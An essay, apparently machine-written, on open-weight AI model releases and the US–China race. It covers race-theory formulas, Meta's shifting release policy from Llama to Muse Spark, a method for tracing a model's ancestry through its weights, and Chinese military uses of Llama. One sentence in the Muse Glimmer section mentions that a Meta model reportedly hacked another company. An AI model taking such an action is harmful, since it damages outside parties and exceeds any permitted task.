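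If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the frontier. Suppose making a system safe takes six more months after the rest of it is finished. A developer with a year's lead can do that work and stay ahead, but one with a three-month lead would fall behind. The same problem arises if a safe system runs more slowly than an unsafe one. Having more competitors near the frontier also makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards.

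Bostrom's reasoning also implies that openness makes hardware more important, which would favor the United States as long as it keeps its lead in chips.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, express the connection between leads and safety in a formula. Each team can move faster by taking fewer precautions, and the winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. When all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader chooses

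safety = lead / enmity

up to a maximum of 1. Enmity is 0 if a team doesn't mind who wins and 1 if it thinks a competitor's success would be as bad as a disaster. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the probability of disaster is 40%. If a release cuts the lead to 0.1, the probability rises to 80%.

A release could in principle also reduce enmity, and Armstrong and colleagues mention sharing technology as a way to do so. If enmity fell to 0.1 along with the lead, the leader would take full precautions. But a release seems unlikely to reduce enmity that much while the United States is restricting China's access to chips.

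Bostrom himself raises several counterarguments. Openness may do little harm while dangerous AI is still far off, because the information would have spread by the critical time anyway. Commey's formula supports this: after five years, even a rival with an average wait of 14 months has only about a 1% chance of still lacking a substitute. A developer could therefore start open and close later, but keeping that option means it can't credibly promise to share the benefits of advanced AI. Such a promise is one of the main attractions of openness, since competitors who expect a share have less reason to rush. Outsiders may also contribute more to safety than to performance, because developers can fool themselves more easily about safety. Secrecy is a political worry too, and Krakovna (2016) notes in *Clopen AI* that many people fear concentrating the power to create advanced AI and choose its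 values.

Later theorists question whether a closer race is always more dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that letting a laggard catch up raises the risk of disaster, as Bostrom would expect, if hostility between the competitors is moderate or the laggard is too far behind to have much chance of winning. But a very hostile laggard that is only somewhat behind may see cutting corners on safety as its only way to win. In that case, letting it catch up makes a disaster less likely.

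Releasing weights also lets competitors see how good a developer's model is, which Armstrong and colleagues would generally consider dangerous. In their theory, the more capable team is certain to win if both take the same precautions. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) allow for luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They find that countries cut back on safety when they learn they are close in capability and compete less when they learn they are far apart. They also find that public knowledge of everyone's capabilities is safer than each country knowing only its own, unless a small advantage in performance nearly guarantees victory.

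Open models may also weaken the commercial motive to race, according to a post on the forum LessWrong, *How do open AI models affect incentive to race*. As in Habibi's theory, a closed developer can charge only for what its model adds to a free one. Suppose a customer values the closed model at $50 a month and the free one at $30, and an upgrade would raise the closed model's value to $60. The upgrade lets the developer charge $10 more, and would still do so if the free model's value rose to $40. But if the developer expects the free model's value to reach $55, the upgrade will eventually earn only $5 a month per customer, so the developer has less reason to make it.

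One commenter replied that governments respond differently from firms. China's government might decide it is too far behind to catch up, and spend its money elsewhere. If an open model then brings its researchers close to the frontier, investing in AI becomes worthwhile again, and thin profits matter much less to a state than to a firm. The LessWrong calculation also leaves out the possibility that open models make closed ones easier to train.

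A leader can also use its technology to bargain. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies agreements in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard gives up the most dangerous research. It compares these to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear power in return for not building bombs. The leader has a reason to keep sharing because the laggard can always start racing again. When the rewards for winning are high, such a deal works only if the gap is neither too large nor too small. A firm that publishes its weights gives a rival state the technology without a promise in return, and the firm's own government can no longer offer that model in a deal.

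## Meta's release decisions from 2023 to 2026, and those of other American firms

Meta changed its policy on releasing weights several times between 2023 and 2026. Its executives usually explained the changes in public letters, interviews and earnings calls, and their reasons are worth comparing with the company's commercial position at the time.

### Llama 1 and Llama 2

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of the first Llama, in four sizes of up to 65 billion parameters, only to researchers who applied for them, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. About a week later somebody posted the files on the message board 4chan as a BitTorrent download, making them available to anyone. By the developers' own figures, the largest Llama scored 63 on MMLU, the general-knowledge test that Habibi used. GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, scored 70, and GPT-4, which came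 out in March, scored 86.

In June 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Zuckerberg to ask how Meta had weighed the risks of the release. They worried mainly about fraud, malware and harassment.

Meta published Llama 2 deliberately, under a licence that allowed free commercial use. Any company whose products already had more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission. Licensees could not use the model's outputs to improve other large language models, and an attached policy banned military use and espionage. Zuckerberg explained the user cap on an earnings call the following week, saying that if companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google were going to resell Llama, Meta should get part of the revenue. He did not expect the amount to be large in the near term.

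The cap depended on a company's size, not its nationality. It covered Tencent, whose WeChat app had more than a billion users, but smaller Chinese companies could build on Llama 2 as freely as American ones. The largest version scored 69 on MMLU, close to GPT-3.5. It was much weaker at programming, solving 30% of the problems on a test where GPT-4 solved 67%.

In November 2024, Meta exempted American defence agencies and their contractors from its ban on military use, days after Pomfret and Pang reported that Chinese military researchers had used Llama. American contractors had good reason to obey the ban because Meta could sue them, but the researchers in China had faced no real penalty for ignoring it.

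### Zuckerberg's case for openness in July 2024

Llama 3.1 came closer to the frontier than any of Meta's other open releases. Its largest version had 405 billion parameters and was trained on more than 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Meta reported an MMLU score of 88.6, against 88.7 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, released ten weeks earlier. Good models are hard to tell apart at scores this high, and on GPQA, a set of harder science questions, Llama 3.1 scored 51 against 59 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Meta also relaxed the licence to let developers train other models on Llama's outputs if they put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name.

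Zuckerberg had already told investors in February 2024 that openness would lead outsiders to make Meta's models safer and cheaper to run, might make its tools an industry standard, and would attract researchers to the company. He said Meta's data and products would still set it apart. In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, a letter published with Llama 3.1, he added that Meta's business was not selling access to models, so releasing them did not undercut its revenue as it would a closed developer's. He also expected competition to be so close that releasing one model would not give away a large advantage over the next best.

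In the letter, Zuckerberg also argued that closing American models would not keep them from China, because rival states are good at espionage, a model fits on a thumb drive and most technology companies guard their files poorly. He thought a world of closed models would probably leave a few large companies and America's adversaries with the best AI, while start-ups, universities and small businesses went without. Confining American developers to closed models would also, in his view, raise the chance that the United States would not lead at all. He proposed a strong open ecosystem instead, with leading companies working closely with the government and its allies to let them use each advance first.

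Zuckerberg was right that a model can fit on a thumb drive, since the largest Llama 3.1 takes up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per weight and one-terabyte drives exist. But a spy agency that steals a model may share it with only a few trusted laboratories, whereas publication can reach many more people. The Chinese Llama Community had working download links for Llama 2 two days after Meta announced it. Zuckerberg gave no example of a rival stealing a leading model's weights, and better security would weaken his argument. In terms of Commey's theory, he assumed that rivals could already steal models so quickly that a release hardly shortened their wait.

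In an April 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta would stop releasing models openly if a model's capabilities changed qualitatively and releasing it no longer seemed responsible.

### Llama 4 and the closed Muse Spark

In April 2025 Meta published two Llama 4 models and said that the larger one performed about as well on reasoning and coding as V3, an open-weight model from the Chinese firm DeepSeek. It also previewed a third, far bigger model, which it then held back. Meta later admitted to using specialised, unreleased versions to raise its benchmark scores, according to Fortune (2026). On one public ranking, in which users vote between anonymous answers, the version Meta submitted came second, while the downloadable version came 32nd. *Life After Llama* recounts critics' allegations that Llama 4's training data contained benchmark answers.

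Llama 4 was also not a reasoning model, unlike the best models of the time. Reasoning models work through a problem step by step before they answer. OpenAI and DeepSeek had already released theirs, and Meta released its first, Muse Spark, 15 months after DeepSeek's R1.

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its cofounder Alexandr Wang as chief AI officer. Zuckerberg became more guarded about openness soon afterwards. In a letter of 30 July on "personal superintelligence", he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source. He justified this caution on an earnings call that day, saying that some models were becoming too big for most outsiders to use and that he wondered whether sharing them would mainly help competitors. He also said that models approaching superintelligence would raise new safety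 concerns.

The change came as Chinese firms were publishing one strong model after another. Today Headline's *Meta changes course on open-source AI as China pushes ahead* reported the computer scientist Andrew Ng's view that the best closed models were still American but most of the best open ones were Chinese. By December the press was reporting that Meta's next model might be closed, according to Ferra.ru's *ИИ-модели Meta откажутся от открытого исходного кода* (2025). The article also reported that Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist and a supporter of open source, was about to leave.

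When Muse Spark came out in April 2026, few people could use it outside Meta's own products, which Fortune pointed out made it even less open than its competitors' paid models. Yet Meta was already planning to publish a version of it, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026). Alexandr Wang conceded in June that Muse Spark was not a leading model. The model had set off internal alerts during development, including some about biological risks, according to Observer's *Alexandr Wang Defends Meta’s Muse Spark as an ‘Appetizer’* (2026). Wang said that Meta had many ways to reduce such risks in its own products, but that this was much harder with an open model.

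### The return to open weights

In July 2026 Meta began selling access to its models for the first time. *Meta Sparks A Price War* reports that it launched Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model, at a lower price than competing models. Two years earlier Zuckerberg had defended openness on the grounds that Meta did not sell access. He voiced support for open source again in July 2026, however, according to Oman Observer's *Meta unveils an open version of its most powerful AI model* (2026).

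Muse Glimmer followed on 10 August. Meta distilled the 30-billion-parameter model from its larger Muse model, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). It can run on a computer with a single graphics card, and Meta did not intend it to compete with the largest models. Meta published it under the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard software licence that permits commercial use without a user cap. The programmer Simon Willison welcomed this as an improvement on the Llama licences in *Introducing Muse Glimmer* (2026).

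Meta published Zuckerberg's essay *The Future is for Everyone* alongside Glimmer, days after one of Meta's models had hacked another company (Chan and Ortutay, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, 2026). Zuckerberg mainly argues that superintelligence is dangerous when only a few people or institutions have it. For example, he says that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, they would win cases they ought to lose, but if everybody had one, courts would be fairer than they are now. He applies the same reasoning to computer security and business.

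Among countries, however, Zuckerberg wants the United States and its allies to stay ahead, because he thinks the leading systems should reflect their values. He calls even a two-month advantage "incredibly valuable", because competitors copy innovations within months, and he supports export controls on chips because they have slowed foreign laboratories. In his 2024 letter, he had dismissed the idea of keeping models from China. The two positions are compatible if chips are much harder to steal or copy than weights, but he does not explain how publishing weights fits with slowing a rival that can download them.

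Meta's practice suggests an answer, which is to publish late. Ars Technica reported in August that Meta had promised the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 within a few weeks, but they took more than two months. On 12 October Meta announced two stronger closed models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, and on 15 October it published Muse Spark Open, introduced in *The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The researcher Nathan Lambert wrote in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026) that this was probably Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training. If so, Meta's competitors had to wait at least two months for the weights, and by then Meta had better models.

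Muse Spark Open was well short of the frontier. Lambert placed it near DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and behind two other Chinese open-weight models, Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.3, released in July and August. Muse Wonder was about level with the best models from OpenAI and Google and behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks. Kimi K3, GLM 5.3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 all beat Muse Spark Open on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests how well AI agents complete coding tasks, according to The Indian Express' *Meta’s open-weight gambit points to AI’s changing global play*.

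The licence for Muse Spark Open is closer to Llama's than to Glimmer's. Companies must display "Built with Muse" on products that use the model and follow an acceptable-use policy. Those above a revenue threshold must also negotiate a separate licence. Lambert puts the threshold at $20 million a month across the whole business, while Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* puts it at $20 million over twelve months, for companies that sell access to the model. Under either threshold, the large cloud companies must negotiate with Meta, as they did for Llama 2. DeepSeek's licence has no revenue threshold.

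In the essay, Zuckerberg also asks for changes in American policy, most of which would help Meta. He wants fewer restrictions on the data that American developers may use for training, because he says the current ones put them at a disadvantage to foreign laboratories. He opposes limits on foreign open-weight models because they would deprive Americans of good AI. He also defends distillation, on the principle that people may learn from anything they can observe, while OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied the government for help against large-scale distillation. Meta has its own reasons to defend the practice. According to a Bloomberg report that Durán relayed, it used other companies' open models, including Alibaba's Qwen, to train Muse Spark. But a rule that lets Meta learn from its competitors' outputs would also let Chinese firms do so.

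Zuckerberg suggests that leading developers give the US government partly trained versions of new models, along with engineers to help use them. The government could then secure critical computer systems before the public release. This would give the US the kind of head start that Commey's formula covers.

### Commercial position, safety or national interest

Safety probably explains some of the delay in opening Muse Spark. Meta credited the model's refusals of dangerous requests to filtering its training data, safety training and guardrails in the system around it. Only the filtering is hard to undo for someone with the weights, who would have to find the missing material and train the model on it. Meta therefore had reason to do more work before releasing the weights.

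But a company that closed its model because it was dangerous would probably become more cautious as its models improved. Meta planned an open version from the start, and six months after withholding Muse Spark it published what was probably a more capable model. The additional safety training may have justified this. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026) reports that Muse Spark Open passed Meta's release criteria, but those criteria are Meta's own. Zuckerberg had announced in his August essay that Meta's independent directors would be able to approve the safety criteria and check each release against them. He does not mention whether they should also consider a release's effect on the national lead.

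National interest is the weakest explanation for the timing. Zuckerberg held in both 2024 and 2026 that the United States should lead by spreading its own open models. By that reasoning, 2025 was the worst year to stop releasing them, because Chinese firms were taking over the open-weight field. Yet Meta published no open successor to Llama 4 for 16 months. A wish to keep American technology from China doesn't fit what Meta's executives said either. In October 2026, Wang expected Chinese developers to use Muse Spark Open and considered this a good outcome, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

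Commercial position fits the sequence better, but being behind is not enough to explain it, because Meta was behind both when it opened Llama in 2023 and when it closed Muse Spark in 2026. Openness had become less useful to Meta by then. In 2023 it had no paid model access to sell, and a free model as good as Llama 2 was rare enough to win developers' attention. By early 2026 Chinese firms were giving away strong models, and Meta was three months away from selling access to its own. It also expected to spend between $125 billion and $145 billion on capital investment that year, up from $72.2 billion in 2025, so it had more spending to recover.

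By October Meta's incentives had changed again. It had a much better model to sell, and free Chinese models already outperformed Muse Spark Open, so releasing that model cost Meta little revenue. This is close to what Habibi's quality threshold predicts. Wang has said that Meta generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for reasons of security and performance. Meta is also only one company, controlled by its founder, and it is easy to construct a commercial explanation after the fact. The most direct evidence for that explanation is Zuckerberg's worry in July 2025 that sharing the largest models might mainly help competitors.

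Muse Spark Open probably did little harm to the American lead. Chinese developers already had Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, so the release did not give them a better model, though they may have learned something from its design. Llama 3.1 posed a greater risk to the lead, because it nearly matched the best closed models on some benchmarks and China's own open models were less advanced than they are now.

### OpenAI, Nvidia and Thinking Machines

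In August 2025 OpenAI released two gpt-oss models, its first language models with published weights since GPT-2 in 2019. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that January, shortly after DeepSeek released R1, that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source, though not all of his colleagues agreed. When gpt-oss came out, he said he wanted the world to build on open AI that came from the United States and reflected democratic values. Hindustan Times' *China's Lead in Open-Source AI Jolts Washington and Silicon Valley* presents the release as a response to pressure from free Chinese models. OpenAI had both national and commercial reasons for the release, since developers who built on Qwen or DeepSeek were lost to both the United States and the company.

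OpenAI said the larger gpt-oss model nearly matched o4-mini, a small closed model it had released less than four months earlier. Two days after releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI released its new flagship, GPT-5, as a closed model. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and computer security. It concluded that the fine-tuned model was at most slightly more capable in biology than existing open-weight models, including Chinese ones. The Chinese releases had allowed OpenAI to argue that gpt-oss would add little biological risk because people could already get similar models.

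Open models complement Nvidia's chips. Nvidia derived some of its earlier Nemotron models from Llama and others from Qwen. It trained its own weights for the Nemotron 3 family, announced in December 2025, and also published much of the training data and the method, which few large developers do. Nvidia benefits from other companies' open models too. When Meta released Glimmer, Nvidia promoted it to developers as able to produce 20,000 tokens a second on one Nvidia processor.

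Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, released its open-weight model Inkling in July 2026. The company also sells Tinker, a service for fine-tuning open-weight models on its servers. A good free model can bring customers to that service, much as the Qwen models bring customers to Alibaba's cloud.

None of these releases put the United States back in the lead in open-weight models. By Lambert's count, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one in October 2026 without Muse Spark Open and Beam, the first model from the American start-up Reflection. He estimated that the new models had roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese open models. He also thought Muse Spark Open could win many users despite trailing, because Western open-weight models tend to attract far more use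 than Chinese ones of the same size and quality.

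## What Chinese developers and military researchers took from Llama

A developer can take four things from a published model. The first is the design, which sets the number and width of the network's layers and the calculations each performs. The second is the weights, which are the result of training. The third, for a popular model, is the software other people have written to run, compress and fine-tune it. The fourth is know-how, which developers pick up mostly from the papers released with models. In its technical report on Llama 3, for example, Meta explained how its engineers kept a training run going through 466 interruptions in 54 days.

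Taking the weights saves a company the most work, because it gets a working model the same day. A company that takes only the design still needs its own data, chips and engineers. Weights therefore improve the best model a rival country can use, while design, software and know-how mainly help it build its own. Critics who say a Chinese company "built on Llama" often don't make clear which of these it took.

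### How to trace a model's ancestry

Most of the files in a published model hold clues to its origin. The configuration file lists the network's dimensions. A match with an older model proves little, because developers tend to choose the same round numbers. Alibaba's first 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and the smallest version of the first Llama both have 32 layers, 32 attention heads (the parts that relate words to one another) and a width of 4,096, yet Alibaba trained its model from scratch. A mismatch is more informative, because engineers can't simply copy weights from one network into another of a different width.

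The weights come in blocks called tensors, each with a name. The names don't affect what the model computes, and anyone can change them with a short script, so unfamiliar names don't show that the weights are new. Familiar names suggest that a developer used the same software as an earlier developer.

Another clue is the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens before the model processes it. Each token has its own weights, so a very different vocabulary usually means the developer trained the model from scratch. One exception came in April 2023, when Chinese researchers added about 20,000 Chinese tokens to the first Llama's vocabulary of 32,000 and continued training from Meta's weights.

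The strongest test compares the weights themselves. Training starts from random numbers, so two models that developers trained separately end up with unrelated weights, even if the design and the data are the same. Fine-tuning usually moves the weights only slightly. One common measure is cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here *a* and *b* are the corresponding tensors from the two models, written as lists of numbers. The top line multiplies matching entries and adds the results, and |a| is the square root of the sum of the squares of *a*'s entries. If a tensor in the older model held only the weights 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1, and the suspected copy had 0.51, −0.19 and 0.1, the similarity would be 0.9997. For large tensors from unrelated models, it is usually close to 0. A long period of further training lowers the similarity, and a developer can disguise a copy by reordering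 parts of the network. The test requires both sets of weights, so outsiders can't apply it to a model that a military laboratory keeps private.

Llama is the most common source of reused code in transformers, a Hugging Face library that contains reference code for running most open models. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, counted 288 core blocks of code that models in the library take from another model. Llama supplied 80 of them, to 47 other designs, and DeepSeek-V3 came next with 13. In 2023, 13% of newly added designs took at least two of their three core blocks from another model, and by 2025 the share was 81%. Around 2024, the library's maintainers began writing new models as edits of older ones, which explains part of the rise. Türkoğlu therefore treats these figures as a measure of code reuse, not of influence on design.

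In their technical reports, developers also describe what they borrowed. A company has some reason to exaggerate its originality, so an admission of borrowing is good evidence that it happened, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that it didn't.

### The dispute over Yi-34B

The Beijing start-up 01.AI, founded by the computer scientist Kai-Fu Lee, published Yi-34B in early November 2023. The model topped Hugging Face's ranking of open models, and a funding round led by Alibaba's cloud unit valued the company at $1 billion. A developer with the username ehartford then wrote on the model's Hugging Face page that Yi used exactly Llama's architecture, except that two tensors had different names. Another user found that the tensors Llama's software calls "input_layernorm" and "post_attention_layernorm" were named "ln1" and "ln2" in Yi. The developer's post was a friendly request to use the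 original names, so that existing tools for Llama would work on Yi without changes.

Some Chinese media took the new names as a sign that 01.AI had tried to hide a copy. On 14 November the company's open-source director, Richard Lin, apologised, saying that the team had renamed the tensors during training experiments and forgotten to change them back. The company denied intending to mask the model's source, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech unicorn 01.AI admits ‘oversight’ in changing name of AI model*. TechNode (2023) reported that the company told Chinese outlets the design was based on the proven structure of GPT. This was accurate but left out that 01.AI had started from Llama, Meta's version of that structure, as its own technical report, *Yi* (2024), later acknowledged.

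In February 2024, The New York Times wrote that 01.AI had built on Meta's technology by training its system with new data. EleutherAI, a non-profit group that trains open models, replied that the newspaper had misread a discussion on Hugging Face. It found that Meta had invented none of the main features that distinguish Llama 2 from the original transformer, the 2017 design behind nearly all language models, and that all of them had appeared in published papers. Google researchers introduced one of the calculations inside each layer and grouped-query attention, which makes large models cheaper to run. Zhuiyi Technology, a Chinese company, developed the method for tracking word positions. Meta had also kept its training code private and said almost nothing useful about its data, so 01.AI had to produce its own code and data.

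The files support EleutherAI's view that 01.AI did not start from Meta's weights. No Llama model then available had Yi-34B's width of 7,168, and Yi-34B's vocabulary of 64,000 tokens is twice the size of Llama 2's. 01.AI trained the model on 3.1 trillion tokens of English and Chinese. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations per parameter per token. By that estimate, Yi-34B took about 6.3 × 10²³ calculations, three quarters of the 8.4 × 10²³ for the largest Llama 2. 01.AI would have needed far fewer if it had started from Meta's weights.

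But EleutherAI probably understates the value of Llama's design. Türkoğlu cites earlier experiments that tested many published changes to the transformer in one shared setting and found that most did not improve it. Knowing which few to combine is therefore useful, and Llama offered a combination that Meta had already tested at great expense. 01.AI ran its own architectural experiments and still kept most of Llama's choices. It used grouped-query attention in its small model as well as its large one, adjusted the sizes of some layers, and extended the text the model could handle at once to 200,000 tokens. *Yi* attributes the model's performance mainly to the quality of its data.

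01.AI gained more clearly from the software. Once it had restored the two names, developers could run and fine-tune Yi with tools they already used for Llama. One commenter objected that this would place Yi under Meta's licence, with its user cap, because the licence covered Meta's code as well as the weights. Someone who had helped add Llama to the transformers library replied that the licence did not cover the library's version of the code. Meta benefited too. EleutherAI observed that a company now put itself at a disadvantage if it ignored Llama's conventions, as expected under the standard-setting argument for open releases.

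### Llama's design in the first Qwen and DeepSeek models

Alibaba acknowledged Llama's influence more directly. *Qwen Technical Report* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, September 2023) says the team adopted Llama's approach to training, and it lists their changes to Llama's architecture. Most of the changes were small, such as extra adjustable terms in the attention calculation and higher numerical precision in the method for tracking word positions. The team built their tokenizer from one of OpenAI's and added Chinese words and characters, for a total of about 152,000 tokens. They trained the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, on 3 trillion tokens.

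Alibaba's tests show how much a company could do with Llama's design and data of its own. Alibaba's model scored 66.3 on MMLU, against 55.0 for the Llama 2 of similar size and 69.8 for the largest Llama 2, which was five times as large. On C-Eval, a set of Chinese examination questions, it scored 72.1, against 50.1 for the largest Llama 2. Meta had released Llama 2 only two months earlier, so Alibaba must have begun work before then, and the first Llama probably helped it more.

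DeepSeek's first general-purpose model, DeepSeek LLM, largely followed Llama's detailed design, according to its January 2024 technical report. The company made the network deeper, with 95 layers in the 67-billion-parameter version compared with 80 in the largest Llama 2, and used its own tokenizer and 2 trillion tokens of training data. Four months later DeepSeek moved away from this design with V2, which had a new form of attention that needs much less memory and used only a fraction of its weights for each token.

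Qwen stayed closer to Llama for longer. In the transformers library, the attention code for Qwen3, which Alibaba released in 2025, differs from Llama's mainly in a normalization step, which adds two lines and changes two others. Türkoğlu warns that two lines can matter a great deal in training and that the code leaves out the data, the scale and the training method. Alibaba credited other researchers for this step, which had been in the literature since 2023. By 2025, a Chinese laboratory could have taken the same parts from dozens of models or directly from the papers.

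### Chinese models made from Llama's weights

A derivative model depends on Meta much more directly. The Chinese-language versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 are the clearest examples, because their makers named the base model.

DeepSeek made more ambitious use of Llama in January 2025, when it released six smaller models alongside R1, its reasoning model. It made them by fine-tuning existing open-weight models, four from the Qwen family and two from Llama, on about 800,000 examples, most of them problems with step-by-step solutions generated by R1. The two Llama models had 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. R1 itself was built on DeepSeek's own V3, so it contained none of Meta's weights.

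These models also brought Chinese technology to the United States. Meta had not yet released a reasoning model, but anyone in the country could download a version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained to reason using its own data. DeepSeek didn't need Llama to achieve this result. By its own figures, the 70-billion-parameter Llama version solved 70.0% of the problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, while a Qwen version less than half that size solved 72.6%.

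The table lists the models discussed so far, together with ChatBIT, a military model.

| Model | Public by | Llama's design | Llama's weights | Chinese developers' own training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B | September 2023 | Yes, with changes | No | 3 trillion tokens |
| Yi-34B | November 2023 | Yes, with changes | No | 3.1 trillion tokens |
| DeepSeek LLM 67B | January 2024 | Yes, with more layers | No | 2 trillion tokens |
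| ChatBIT | June 2024 (paper only) | Yes | Yes | About 100,000 dialogue records |
| Llama3.1-8B-Chinese-Chat | July 2024 | Yes | Yes | More than 100,000 pairs of answers |
| R1 distilled into Llama 70B | January 2025 | Yes | Yes | About 800,000 examples |

### ChatBIT

The best-known military use of Llama is ChatBIT, a model for answering questions about military subjects. *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, June 2024) described the model in a Chinese defence journal. Three of the paper's six authors worked at the Beijing Institute of Technology, one at Minzu University, and two at institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA).

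The "open-source intelligence" in the title means intelligence drawn from public material such as news reports, not anything related to open-source software. The researchers considered ordinary language models unsuitable for this work because such models invent too many facts, so they fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on about 100,000 dialogue records they had collected online.

ChatBIT was almost certainly built on the first Llama, although several accounts name Llama 2. Pomfret and Pang, whose Reuters article made the case widely known in November 2024, called the base model Llama 2 13B but dated its release to February 2023, five months before Meta released Llama 2. Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, also names Llama 2 but cites Meta's February 2023 paper and a training corpus of one trillion tokens. Both details fit only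 the first Llama, since Meta trained Llama 2 on two trillion tokens. *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025), a commentary from RSIS, a research institute in Singapore, names Llama 2 as well. Zhang and colleagues wrote "LLaMA-13B" in their abstract, which is how Meta wrote the name of the first generation. They also compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, a chatbot that American researchers had made from the first Llama.

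It is not known whether the ChatBIT team had Meta's approval to use the first Llama or worked from a leaked copy. Either way, critics who cite ChatBIT against Meta's later policy of free commercial release are citing a model built on a version of Llama that predates the policy.

News reports also spread a misleading figure for ChatBIT's ability. Pomfret and Pang had written that ChatBIT beat some other models that were roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4, but the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Chinese researchers build military AI using Meta’s open-source Llama model* put ChatBIT itself at around 90% of GPT-4's performance. The 90% figure appears to go back to Vicuna, whose makers announced in March 2023 that it had reached 90% of the quality of ChatGPT, then a weaker system than GPT-4. They used GPT-4 as the judge and called the evaluation unscientific.

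Zhang and colleagues report modest results. They used BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. ChatBIT beat Vicuna by 2.4 points on BLEU and by 1.6 to 3.2 points on three versions of ROUGE. Fine-tuning on military dialogues could produce that margin just by teaching the model to phrase its answers like the reference ones. Cheung describes an example from the paper that suggests some gain in knowledge. When asked about the US Army Research Laboratory, ChatBIT gave an accurate description and Vicuna gave a wrong one. Vicuna was also more than a year old by mid-2024 and easy to beat.

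Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called 100,000 records a "drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models. But those trillions are for training from scratch, and 100,000 examples is a normal amount for fine-tuning. Pineau had reason to doubt that the records added much capability, but that also means most of what ChatBIT could do came from Meta's weights.

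Reuters could not confirm ChatBIT's capabilities, and the researchers did not say whether anyone had put it into service. They hoped to extend it to strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions. Meta replied that any use of its models by the PLA broke its acceptable-use policy. Days later, Meta made an exemption for American defence agencies and contractors that covered cybersecurity and intelligence, according to RSIS.

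### Other military work with Llama

Some less famous cases did involve Llama 2, which makes them better evidence about Meta's open releases. Researchers at the state aircraft maker AVIC used it in a simulation of jamming enemy radar, according to Cheung. Llama chose the overall settings, and a second AI system that learned by trial and error adjusted the tactics during the fight. The researchers reported that this raised the score for successful jamming by about 25 to 31%. Researchers at an institute of the arms manufacturer NORINCO explored using Llama 2 to make simulated troops behave more realistically in exercises. Cheung also describes work on Llama-based tools to summarise reports and classify incidents for the police, including in the city of Yueqing.

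*Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study for the security company Recorded Future, found several patent applications from PLA institutions that involve language models in intelligence work. In an October 2024 application, the National University of Defense Technology proposed a system for processing satellite images and repeatedly referred to small versions of Llama 2 and Code Llama, Meta's programming model. Two months later, a group that included Geng Guotong, who co-wrote the ChatBIT paper, applied to patent a method for turning English websites into Chinese news briefs. Their application named Llama, but also Qwen, ChatGLM from Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI, and a model from the Chinese firm Baichuan.

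Naming a model in a patent application is weak evidence that the applicant used it. One application from September 2024 lists Gopher and Chinchilla, which Google DeepMind never released, among its possible models. Another describes using OpenAI's paid interface to fine-tune a model for building datasets of political and economic events. If the institute did this, the PLA used an American model even though its weights were private.

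Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Meta, made the most serious accusation against the company. On 9 April 2025 she told a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley that Meta had briefed Chinese officials on AI and other new technologies from 2015, hoping to enter the Chinese market. She said those briefings were directly linked to China's military use of Llama. Meta called her testimony "divorced from reality" and full of false claims, and said it did not operate its services in China.

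Wynn-Williams worked at Meta until 2017, so she could speak from experience about the early briefings but not about Llama, which was released six years later. Nothing in the published accounts of ChatBIT suggests that its makers needed whatever Meta told officials in 2015. They had Llama's weights, a dataset from the internet and widely known fine-tuning methods.

### DeepSeek and Qwen in military tenders

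Chinese military buyers showed strong interest in DeepSeek soon after it released R1. Haver found more than 150 references to the company in procurement documents from the PLA and the defence industry by late May 2025, the earliest from February. Some documents came up more than once, so the number of documents is below 150. References to Qwen and ChatGLM were much rarer. A Reuters investigation that TechCentral carried in October 2025 also found more references to DeepSeek, with a dozen PLA tenders from that year mentioning it and one mentioning Qwen.

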